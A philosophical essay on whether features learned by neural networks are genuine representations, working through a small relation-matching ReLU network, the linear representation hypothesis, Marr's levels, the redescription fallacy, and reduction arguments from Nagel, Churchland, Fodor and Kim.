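# Whether Learned Features in Neural Networks Are Representations When the Network Can Be Described in Purely Physical Terms

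## Networks, features and levels of description

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. A learned feature is a property of the network's input, such as a curve in an image or the sentiment of a film review, that a pattern of activity inside the trained network tracks. Researchers routinely call these patterns representations, meaning that a pattern stands for a curve roughly as a symbol on a map stands for a church. Critics answer that nothing in the machine stands for anything, because an engineer could describe all of it as matrix arithmetic, or as voltages in a chip, without mentioning curves or reviews. Philosophers and psychologists have had much the same argument about brains for decades. Networks make a cleaner test case because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, researchers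 can record and alter what happens inside a network far more freely than what happens inside a brain.

### Weights, activations and a small example

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total to produce its activation. A common choice is ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input. A large language model has billions of weights, and because no engineer chose their values, people have to find out afterwards what the activity in the middle layers has to do with the task.

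A network small enough to check by hand, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues constructed, shows all the parts. It takes two pairs of inputs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), where each input is 0 or 1. The output shows whether the relation in the first pair, alike or unlike, is also the relation in the second. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of this task in 1983, with objects in place of numbers, and it became a standard test of abstract thought because it turns on a relation between relations. People and chimpanzees succeed at it; pigeons so far have not. The network does it like this:

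h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

a = h₁ + h₂, b = h₃ + h₄

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

An output of 0 means that the relations match, and 1 means that they do not. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), h₁ = ReLU(1) = 1, h₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0, h₃ = ReLU(−1) = 0 and h₄ = ReLU(1) = 1, so a and b are both 1, and y = 0. If the second input changes to 1, giving (1, 1, 0, 1), then h₁ and h₂ both become ReLU(0) = 0. So a drops to 0 while b stays at 1, and y = ReLU(−1) + ReLU(1) = 1. The network gives the right answer for all sixteen possible inputs, with an output of 0 for eight of them and 1 for the other eight.

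### Directions in activation space

The activations of one layer, written as a list, give a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each neuron. In the example, the hidden layer has four neurons, so its activation space has four dimensions, and the input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces the point h = (1, 0, 0, 1). The two lists just happen to match for this input. A direction in the space assigns a number to each neuron. To find how far a point lies along a direction, we multiply each activation by the number for that neuron and add the results. A neuron in the next layer performs the same operation on its inputs.

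The direction (1, 1, 0, 0) gives h₁ + h₂, which equals a. This sum is 1 when the two values in the first pair differ and 0 when they match. Neither neuron is enough alone, because h₁ is active only for the pair (1, 0) and h₂ only for (0, 1). The feature "the first pair differs" therefore lies along a direction between the two neurons' axes.

No direction in the space of raw inputs separates unlike pairs from like ones. Suppose some weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c were positive for unlike pairs and zero or negative for like ones. Adding the totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which would have to be positive. But adding the totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives the same quantity, which would have to be zero or negative. The first layer therefore puts a property that was only implicit in the inputs into a form that the next step can detect by weighting and adding. Marr (1982), a founder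 of computational neuroscience, made the same observation about numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see that a number is a power of ten and hard to see that it is a power of two, while in binary the reverse is true.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the features of learned networks are, in general, directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, popularized the phrase, but the idea is older. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues trace its appeal to a 2013 finding about the vectors that language models assign to words. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction carried gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the general claim as a sum, h = c₁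 + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a layer's response to the Matterhorn might lie far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak at once.

Single neurons would be simpler to discuss than arbitrary directions, and a neuron's axis is itself a direction. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, many early neurons correspond to features such as curves. But a layer can carry more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap slightly, which *Toy Models of Superposition* named superposition. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong units to study.

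*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged that view. It estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in one open language model have one main job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) responded with measurements on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for any given word or word-part, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This dispute matters little to the question of representation, because both sides accept that something in the activity tracks the features, even though they disagree about which directions carry them.

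The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network encodes a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of a vector. Lee and colleagues consider the weak version, that some features are directions, close to unfalsifiable because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They propose restricting the claim to a specific feature, model, place in the model and set of inputs. The feature is then linearly represented if a weighted sum of the activations at that place, plus a constant, reproduces it on those inputs to within a stated error.

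By that standard, "the first pair differs" is linearly represented in the example's hidden layer, where weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and constant 0 give no error over all sixteen inputs, but not in the input layer. "The relations match" is linearly represented only at y, because the argument that ruled out the raw inputs also rules out the hidden layer.

### Two senses of "representation"

The word "represented" has a weak meaning in that definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that people in machine learning often use "representation" for any intermediate pattern of activation, whatever it does. Critics can accept that the list (1, 0, 0, 1) in the hidden layer is a representation in this loose sense, which requires only that it sit between input and output.

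Philosophers use "representation" more strictly, for a state inside a system that stands for something and so can be wrong about it. A map is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is none, but a puddle that carries information about last night's rain can't be wrong about it. The usual accounts require that a state carry information about a property, that the system use that information, and that error be possible. The definition from Lee and colleagues covers the first requirement, and they add a separate test for use, but neither mentions error. Confirming the linear representation hypothesis for a feature would therefore not settle whether the feature is a representation in the strict sense. Refuting it wouldn't settle this either, because states arranged in a circle might stand for the days of the week as well as states arranged in a line could.

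"Feature" also has two meanings. It can mean a direction in the network or something in the world, such as a curve or a bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content". The vehicle is the physical or mathematical state that does the representing, and the content is what the state is about, which determines whether it is correct. In the small network, the candidate vehicle is activity along (1, 1, 0, 0), and the candidate content is that the first pair differs. The dispute is over whether that activity has any content.

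### Marr's levels

Most discussions of how one machine can have several true descriptions go back to Marr, who used the example of a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the register does and why. It adds, because addition follows the rules shoppers expect of a bill, such as that the order of the goods doesn't change the total. The algorithmic level describes how the register adds, for example by using Arabic numerals and working from the right, carrying where necessary. The implementation level describes the wires and transistors. Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm with different hardware, and two engineers once built a machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

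For the small network, the computational level is the task of checking whether two relations match, and the algorithmic level is the procedure of comparing within each pair and then comparing the results. The weights and ReLUs are harder to place. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put artificial neurons at the implementation level, and Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, puts matrix multiplication there too. But a ReLU is no more a physical object than a carried digit is, and one could just as fairly call the equations an algorithm that some chip implements. Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, holds that where to draw it is a choice that needs an argument.

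Even the number of levels has never been settled. Marr and Poggio (1976) listed four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) called any complete list arbitrary and added learning and evolution at the top. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, divides the implementation level alone into three.

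Calling a network "really" arithmetic does not specify a level of description. Arithmetic is the top level in Marr's cash register, because it is what the machine is for, but the sums in a neural network are near the bottom. A safer term is "low-level description", meaning an account of a system in terms of its smallest working parts that does not mention meaning. Descriptions of voltages count, as do descriptions of single additions and multiplications, wherever one draws the lines between Marr's levels.

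### One run, three descriptions

Suppose an engineer builds the small network as an electronic circuit in which a high voltage on a wire codes 1 and a low voltage codes 0, and feeds it the input (1, 0, 0, 1).

One can describe what happens next as physics. The voltage rises on the first and fourth input wires and stays low on the second and third. Transistors switch, current flows through only some paths, and the output wire settles at a low voltage.

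One can describe the network's computation as arithmetic: 1 − 0 is 1, 0 − 1 is −1 and is set to 0, and so on through a = 1 and b = 1 to y = 0.

Or one can say that the first pair differs, and so does the second, so they match.

All three descriptions are of a single event, but they group events differently. The arithmetic would also be true of a Tinkertoy version, which would have no voltages. The third description fits even more cases. When the input is (0, 1, 0, 1), h₂ is active instead of h₁ and the intermediate sums change, but the two values in each pair still differ, so the pairs still match. Four of the sixteen inputs share that description. When the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), all three descriptions change: the output wire goes high, y is 1, and the values in the first pair are now the same while those in the second still differ.

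A sceptic could object that the third description is only one reading among several. The output is also 1 exactly when an odd number of inputs are on, so another observer might call the device a parity checker and never think about matching pairs. This is a fair objection about which content the states have, if they have any, and settling it would require looking at how the states arise and what the device is for. The objection about arithmetic and voltages is broader, because it would rule out the parity reading too. Both sides accept the first two descriptions and can accept that each is complete in its own terms. They disagree about whether the truth of those two counts against the third.

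## The argument that a network is only arithmetic

Critics who think that a network's arithmetic or voltages count against calling its features representations usually use a word such as "just" or "only". In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributed ChatGPT's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called large language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote both remarks in *Going Whole Hog* as examples of a fallacy. They point out that although Michael Jordan is a basketball player, it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

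That is a little quick, because people often leave premises unstated. With the premises filled in, the redescription argument looks like this:

1. One can describe every step a network takes, from input to output, in low-level terms that do not mention concepts or meaning.
2. Such a description leaves nothing out.
3. Whatever such a description does not mention is not there.
4. Therefore the network contains no representations.

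### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true. Seven short equations describe everything the small matching network does, and none has a term for pairs, likeness or difference. A description of a language model would include billions of multiplications, but it would be the same kind of description.

Premise 2 is true if it means that the description includes every step of the calculation, because anyone with the equations and an input can work out y without needing a concept to supply a missing step. It is false if it means that the description includes every fact about the network. The equations imply that the output is 0 for exactly eight of the sixteen inputs, but the description doesn't include this fact.

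Facts that depend on the network's surroundings don't follow from the equations. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a hundred-dollar bill, which is dyed linen and cotton. A chemist could list every fibre without finding out what the bill will buy, because that depends on how people treat it. What a state is about may depend on its surroundings too. Geiger and colleagues note that philosophers often tie a state's content to its causes as well as its effects. A critic can repair premise 2 by widening the low-level description to cover the network's training and the world around it.

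The argument then depends on premise 3, which is false as stated. Half the inputs give 0, even though the equations do not state this. A weaker version is much more plausible, namely that whatever a complete low-level description neither states nor implies is not there. But that version does not allow the critic to reach the conclusion just by observing that the equations contain no word for "differs". The critic would have to show that facts about content do not follow from all the low-level facts, including those about history and surroundings, which is what the two sides already disagree about.

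Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, gave the name "Redescription Fallacy" to the mistake of concluding that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity merely because its operations can be explained in less abstract and more deflationary terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it can be described as hammers striking strings, and a brain could not produce thought, because its activity can be described as neurons firing. The piano example shows that the inference is bad in general. The brain example is harder for the critic to answer, because the critic presumably believes that people represent things. Anyone who applies premise 3 to networks has to apply it to brains too, or point to a difference between them other than the existence of a low-level description.

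Millière and Buckner accept an argument from low-level facts if it comes with evidence that a system defined in those terms can't implement the capacity. For example, if we take the ReLUs out of the small network, a becomes (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁), which is 0 for every input. So does b, so y is always 0. Different weights wouldn't help, because weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums, and no weighted sum of the inputs does this task. This argument uses only arithmetic, and it proves that a purely linear network can't compute whether the relations match.

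Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, attempts something similar for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Klein argues that human language requires data structures richer than an ordered list, such as graphs, and that transformers support lists at best. The paper is a draft, and Klein is not entirely happy with it. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that language models represent things in a different format from people. Klein takes for granted that the models represent the world.

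### Three meanings of "only"

The redescription argument is appealing partly because the statement that a network is only a machine can mean three different things: that the network is only physics, only linear algebra or only next-token prediction.

Networks, brains, maps and puddles can all be described in purely physical terms, so the fact that a network can be described this way doesn't show whether its learned features are representations. A church symbol on a map is ink on paper, and it still represents a church.

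"Only arithmetic" is more accurate than "only linear algebra", because ReLU is not a linear operation, and we have just seen how removing it affects the small network. But arithmetic also has a lower-level description. Klein points out that by the critic's reasoning "no computer really does linear algebra anyway", since underneath there are only logic gates. The gates can in turn be described in terms of voltages.

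The step from voltages to numbers also needs an interpretation. In the electronic version of the small network, a high voltage counts as 1 because the engineer chose that code. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, makes the same point about strings of bits in a phone. One string could be a whole number, a piece of text or a date, and the phone's physical state at that moment doesn't determine which. So a critic who grants that the machine multiplies matrices has already accepted one higher-level description and needs a reason to reject further ones.

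One possible reason to say that the chip does arithmetic is that its causal structure matches the structure of the arithmetic, whatever anyone thinks about it. That is a reasonable answer, but it raises the question of whether the same causal structure also matches a higher-level process, such as comparing pairs. Geiger and colleagues warn that the rules for matching have to be fairly strict, because loose ones would allow too many claims about representation.

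A critic could also deny that the arithmetic is really there. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that symbolic computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" rather than an intrinsic physical process, and that only a being with experiences can divide continuous physics into meaningful states. This position is consistent, but the paper is about consciousness, and a critic who borrows its reasoning can no longer say that a network is really just arithmetic. The difference between a brain and a chip would then come from experience rather than from the level of description.

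### Next-token prediction

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge number of texts. "Only next-token prediction" is therefore a claim about a training objective, not a low-level description. In Marr's terms, it belongs with "the cash register adds". It specifies a task but leaves out every step between the input and the prediction, so it cannot support premise 2.

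Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, now define the redescription fallacy more narrowly, as the inference that because developers train models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all the models do, and they therefore cannot reason. They argue that this inference ignores later training, in which developers optimise a model for other things, such as following instructions. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, illustrate this confusion with evolution. If a simple objective always produced a simple system, people would be "just next-child producers".

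*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a better argument from training: since training is about tokens from start to finish, any implicit beliefs a model has must be about statistical correlations between tokens. This argument does not rest on premise 3, and it is compatible with a model's states being about something. The dispute is over what they are about. One reply, in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), is that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is also a problem in arithmetic. The training objective contains many such problems, so a model might meet it by learning to solve them. But the model might instead have memorised which token usually comes next, and we can't tell which happened from the objective alone.

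In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask where a reduction should stop. They argue that if a language model isn't really a joke teller because it works by predicting tokens, then it isn't really a token predictor either, because it works by crunching numbers. They think nobody is tempted to go that far, because developers optimised the model to predict tokens and this history gave it that function. Newport's appeal to multiplications suggests that some people are tempted, however.

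Functions can change, though. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children took to it and the manufacturer developed it for them, adding colours and moulds. On their view, WD-40 is still only a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the manufacturer doesn't seem to have reworked the basic product for that use. They think language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

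This argument may be right about functions, but it settles little about representation, because it concerns what the whole system is for, while the dispute over features concerns states inside the system. It also gives no reason to think that a model is more than a token predictor before its later training, and Hussain and colleagues note that the first stage of training uses the vast majority of the data and computing power.

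Their other argument is about explanation, and it applies to both stages. A model that answers questions about baseball and a model that gives baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is not much help with whisking eggs. A defender of the slogan could reply that the models learned from different texts, which is true but doesn't explain what each model took from its texts or how it uses that.

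Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that a model learns a network of associations among tokens. They compare the slogan that models just predict the next token to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, on which natural selection acts only on genes. But biologists also had to study how genes work together in a genome, partly because a gene can spread copies of itself while damaging the genome that carries it. Similarly, the fact that a model writes a paragraph one token at a time does not explain how the paragraph comes to be organised. The analogy makes it plausible that there is more to find inside a model, but finding it requires experiments.

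For an explicit statement of the slogan, they quote Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, who had written that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replied that he had never meant to endorse a reductionist view and that "cast as" would have been a better phrase than "reduced to". He uses words like "just" and "really" to make a point about when a word such as "belief" is appropriate, not to claim anything about what models ultimately are.

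He still urges caution about the word "belief". A simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water, and he thinks the word applies most naturally to systems that can check things in this way. He thinks it becomes more fitting as developers add cameras, tools and bodies. This caution rests on what a system can do, so it could be sound even if the redescription argument fails completely.

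### When two explanations compete

A more careful critic can claim only that nobody has a reason to believe in things that the low-level description doesn't mention, without claiming that they don't exist. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. If a loose shutter explains the noises in an old house, the noises are no longer evidence of a ghost, although there might still be one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues analyse arguments of this kind against beliefs and other mental states in chatbots, and the same analysis applies to representations. The critic begins with a low-level account that explains everything the network does. The critic must then show that this account is incompatible with the representational one, and that it is the better of the two.

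Cappelen and Dever think that such an argument fails at the start, because it isn't clear what the low-level account is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain how models understand questions, the critic has conceded that they understand. If understanding is left out, the critic has assumed that they don't. But the critic has a third option, which is to pick something that both sides accept, such as the text a chatbot produces or the 0 on the small network's output wire. Arithmetic does explain those.

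The argument therefore depends on whether the explanations compete. The shutter competes with the ghost as an explanation of the noise because it would have made the same noise in an unhaunted house. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that some explanations of chatbots compete in this way. Developers train models on human writing, which is full of reports of conscious experience, so a model would plausibly produce similar reports whether or not it had any experiences.

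In the small network, by contrast, the state that supposedly represents "the first pair differs" is the number *a*, which is part of the arithmetic. One can explain the network's output by the arithmetic or by the matching relations, but anyone who accepts the arithmetic must also accept that this state exists. A critic can still deny that *a* has any content, but the arithmetic doesn't support that denial.

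An engineer could build a device that gives the same outputs as the small network by storing the sixteen answers in a lookup table and finding the right row. No state in the device would track whether the first pair differs. "It compares the pairs" and "it looks up the answer" are rival explanations, and someone could decide between them by opening the device and changing its internal states. "It is doing arithmetic" competes with neither, because a chip could do either job with arithmetic. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues likewise argue that a language model would multiply matrices whether it relied on shallow pattern matching or had a general ability to work out what other people believe.

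Most people accept that a neurophysiological explanation and a psychological explanation of the same action can both be true. Anyone who argues that a low-level explanation of a network rules out a higher-level one must either deny that humans have beliefs too or explain why the argument applies only to machines. The best reason for applying it to both is that low-level causes may fully account for behavior and leave higher-level ones with no effect, which is an old problem about minds in general.

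Even if the explanations did compete, the usual reason for preferring the low-level one, that it posits fewer things, would settle the matter only if the two were otherwise equal. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that they are not, because "it multiplies matrices" fits any output and so predicts none. "It can work out what others believe" makes predictions that could fail. Psychologists test this ability in children with a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, and ask where the owner will look for it. If a model passes because it can work out what others believe, it should also pass quite different tests of that ability.

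They are right about the slogan but not about the full low-level description. Anyone with the weights and enough time could calculate the exact probability that a model gives to every possible next token, and the small network's equations predict all sixteen of its outputs. But the separate calculations don't group cases as a description in terms of pairs does. A critic could reply that such groupings are only a convenience for people who can't follow billions of multiplications, and the appeal to prediction doesn't answer that reply.

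Some critics argue instead that a network lacks something a mental state requires, so the higher-level explanation is not even a candidate. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021), for example, denied that language models have communicative intent, partly because their training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". A critic of representation could similarly state what representing something requires and show that networks don't have it. That would be a serious argument, but it would depend entirely on the premise about what representing requires, and the fact that the network multiplies and adds would be irrelevant.

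### What the critic gets right

None of these replies shows that any network represents anything, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they make no positive case for cognition in language models. A piano can produce harmony even though it is hammers and strings, but someone has to listen to a particular piano to find out whether it is in tune. Similarly, someone has to examine a particular network to find out whether it has representations.

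People can also easily describe a system using concepts it doesn't have. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) observes that a thermostat's response to temperature is real and measurable even though the device is "just" a bimetallic strip. But that response would be a poor reason to credit the thermostat with a concept of warmth. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, counts it as an error to conclude from next-token training that a model has no access to meaning, and an opposite error to conclude from its fluent prose that it has beliefs and feelings.

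The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, and Putnam denied that the trail in itself represents anything. A similar doubt applies to the small network, because the parity reading fits its outputs as well as the matching reading does. A perfect fit therefore can't show whether the outputs are about parity, matching, or anything at all.

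## What reducing a thing to its parts does to it

Engineers can trace every answer a neural network gives back to its arithmetic, but this does not by itself show that the network has no representations. Physicists traced the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules without concluding that gases have no temperature. Still, new scientific explanations have sometimes led people to stop believing in a thing, and a critic might expect the same to happen with representations. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that a burning log gave off a substance called phlogiston, and they abandoned the idea after Lavoisier explained burning by the oxygen that the log takes up.

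### Temperature, genes and caloric

In philosophy, a reduction explains a thing or a theory in terms of a more basic one. Most modern discussion starts from Ernest Nagel's 1961 account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*. For Nagel, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's laws and "bridge laws" that connect the vocabulary of the two.

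Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, use the example of a gas. If a gas consists of n molecules of mass m bouncing around in a container according to Newton's laws, one can deduce that

PV = (2n/3) × (mv²/2)

where P is the pressure, V is the volume and mv²/2 is the average energy of motion of a molecule. Physicists already had a law from experiments with thermometers:

PV = μRT

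Here μ is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant and T is the temperature. Algebra alone cannot derive the second law from the first, because the first does not contain T. The second law follows directly once we add the bridge law T = (2n/3μR) × (mv²/2), which makes temperature proportional to the average energy of the molecules.

The theory of molecules has no term for temperature, just as the equations of a network have no term for France. Paul Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, points out that if we demanded a deduction without bridging principles, no theory could reduce another with a different vocabulary, so even temperature would not count as reduced.

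He also thought that Nagel's account had a flaw. Real gases don't quite obey PV = μRT and planets don't quite move in ellipses, but a false law can't follow from true ones. His repair was to say that the new theory implies only an imitation of the old one, stated in the new vocabulary and usually under simplifying assumptions. Scientists then compare the imitation with the original. If the two are close enough, they conclude that the old theory and the new one were describing the same thing. (Nagel's defenders reply that he had allowed for approximation and correction all along.)

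Closeness comes in degrees, and Churchland and Churchland arrange cases from the history of science along a scale. At one end are smooth reductions, in which scientists keep the old thing under a new description, as they did with temperature and with light, which they now describe as electromagnetic waves. At the other end, scientists abandon the old thing. The Churchlands' examples include phlogiston, the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly made things hot. Newtonian mass is in the middle. Newton treated mass as a property of the body alone, while Einstein's theory makes it relative to a frame of reference, so only a modified version of Newton's concept survives.

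The gene also falls in the middle of the scale. Early geneticists pictured it as an indivisible unit that affected a trait, mutated as a whole and passed intact from parent to offspring. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer showed, in a virus that infects bacteria, that mutation and recombination can both happen inside a gene. Biologists later found that a single stretch of DNA can give rise to several proteins. They kept the word "gene" and most of the results of the breeding experiments, but gave up the idea that a gene is indivisible.

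Caloric is the most instructive case for the dispute about networks. Paul Churchland notes that the caloric theory has a "moderately impressive reduction" to modern statistical physics, because treating heat as a fluid gives many of the right answers and physicists can now explain why. But no such fluid exists. Temperature and caloric both reduce, to some extent, to the motion of molecules, yet we accept only temperature as real.

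Whether a reduced thing exists depends on whether something in the lower-level account does most of what the thing was supposed to do, not on reducibility alone. Temperature passes this test because the average energy of molecules evens out between bodies in contact and fixes the pressure of a gas in a sealed container, as temperature should. Caloric, the supposed substance of heat, fails it because nothing in the physics of molecules behaves like a conserved fluid. Nobody was supposed to be able to create caloric, but in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon went on producing heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery.

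In *Collapse of the New Wave*, Endicott objects to calling both ends of the scale "reduction", since replacing a theory is different from reducing it. That seems right as a point about the word, but it doesn't help the critic of representations, who still has to show that a given case is a replacement.

Even the best-known argument for eliminating part of the mind follows this pattern. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland predicted that neuroscience would displace beliefs and desires rather than smoothly reduce them, because he thought common-sense psychology explains and predicts too little and is probably false. The fact that neurons cause all our behaviour would not have been reason enough, since he also believed that molecules cause everything a hot gas does and still accepted that the gas has a temperature.

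### Kinds with many physical forms

Some philosophers have tried to protect the mind by arguing that it can't be reduced in this way. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. If pain were a single physical and chemical state, that state would have to occur in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain and in no creature that can't feel pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, his argument introduced the idea that one mental kind can be "realised" by many physical kinds, so that different physical states amount to pain in different creatures.

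In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to every science above physics. His example is Gresham's law in economics, usually summarised as "bad money drives out good". Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some signing a cheque. A physical description covering them all would be a long list of alternatives, and no law of physics would mention that list. Fodor accepted that each individual event in economics or psychology is a physical event, but he denied that the kinds those sciences rely on correspond to kinds in physics.

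He did not think that every grouping makes a kind. Some events consist of something being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. That description is true of them, but no science uses it because nothing of interest follows from it. Monetary exchanges are different because economists can make generalisations about them that would also hold in cases that haven't happened.

The argument applies easily to language models. Two models trained from different random weights will have different activations in their middle layers. If both represent France, representing France can't be the same thing as having one particular list of activations.

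Having many possible physical forms protects representations from reduction less than one might hope, because temperature has many physical forms too. Churchland and Churchland note that temperature is the average energy of motion of the molecules only in a gas. In a solid, the energy of the vibrating particles keeps switching between motion and stored energy. A hot plasma has no molecules, and in a vacuum temperature depends on the wavelengths of the radiation passing through. Physicists reduced temperature separately for each kind of system. Even in a single jar of gas, countless arrangements of molecules give the same temperature.

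In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) challenged the argument by asking why we should think of pain as one scientific kind if it really does have wildly different physical forms.

Kim compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists discovered that all the millions of green samples they took as evidence for "jade is green" were jadeite, they would have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. Examining some members of a kind normally gives us reason to expect the same of the others, but examining some samples of jade does not. Kim argued that the same would be true of pain. If sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious because of how human brains work, we have no reason to expect the same of Martians with quite different brains.

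The comparison rests on a more general argument. Kim held that scientists sort things into kinds by what they can cause, and that a mental state on a particular occasion can cause only what its physical form can cause. If the physical forms of pain have different causal powers, pain belongs to several kinds and there can be no single science of it. Kim distinguished psychology from alchemy because psychological states have physical forms and alchemical ones don't. He expected psychology to divide into theories of human pain, reptilian pain and so on, each reducible to the biology of the creatures it covers. Critics said this amounted to eliminating pain, and Kim partly agreed. He thought we would keep the concept of pain, but that it would not refer to any single property.

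McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's conclusion that kinds with many physical forms can't be proper scientific kinds. Much depends on how far the forms differ in ways that affect how the thing works. Lawrence Shapiro points out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two interesting realisations of a corkscrew, since the choice of metal doesn't affect how they remove corks. He thinks two devices that work in very different ways will share only dull laws, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

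Silicon and Tinkertoy versions of the small matching network from earlier would be like the two corkscrews, because both would carry out the same comparisons. A lookup table would also get the answers right, but by a different method, and it would have little else in common with the other two.

Researchers could therefore find out whether "represents France" is like jade. They might alter a state in one model and see its answers about France's capital, language and currency all change together. If they then found a similar state in a model they hadn't yet examined, and altering it had the same effects, the comparison with jade would look weak. Training would explain the similarity, since developers train different models on much the same text and adjust the weights until the models give similar answers. If every model needed its own theory, Kim's picture would fit better, but that would threaten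 only a general science of representation. On Kim's account, pain still exists in humans as a particular neural state, and by the same reasoning a representation of France could still exist in a particular model as a particular pattern of activation.

### The causal exclusion argument

Kim is better known for another argument, which he developed over many years and set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He argues that a higher-level property can't cause anything if it is distinct from the physical properties beneath it.

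Suppose someone asks a language model to name the capital of the country that contains Normandy, and the model answers "Paris". A researcher explains that it answered "Paris" because it represented France. Applied to this explanation, Kim's argument runs as follows:

1. The physical state of the chip was enough to cause the output "Paris".
2. If one thing is enough to cause an effect, nothing distinct from it also causes that effect at the same time, except in rare coincidences, such as when two bullets hit a victim at once.
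3. Representing France is distinct from being in that physical state, because another network could represent France while in a different state.
4. So the fact that the model represented France did not cause it to answer "Paris".

Premise 1 follows from the widely held view that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Kim appealed to this view in his 1992 paper to support the claim that a mental state can cause only what its physical form can cause. Any further powers would "magically emerge" at a higher level, he wrote, and physical events would then have causes from outside physics. Premise 2 rules out systematic overdetermination, because it would be strange if everything a network did had two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.

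Unlike the redescription argument, this one does not infer that something is missing because a low-level description leaves it out. Its conclusion is also weaker, since the model might represent France even if representing France had no effects. But such a representation would be of little use to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports a widespread belief that psychological explanation depends on mental causation, and explaining a network's answers by what it represents presumably depends on causation in the same way. Someone who also holds that only things with causal powers are real can conclude that there is no such property as representing France.

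Kim himself used the argument to support reduction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, he offered physicalists who believe in multiple realisation a choice: either mental types make no causal difference, or they are identical with physical types.

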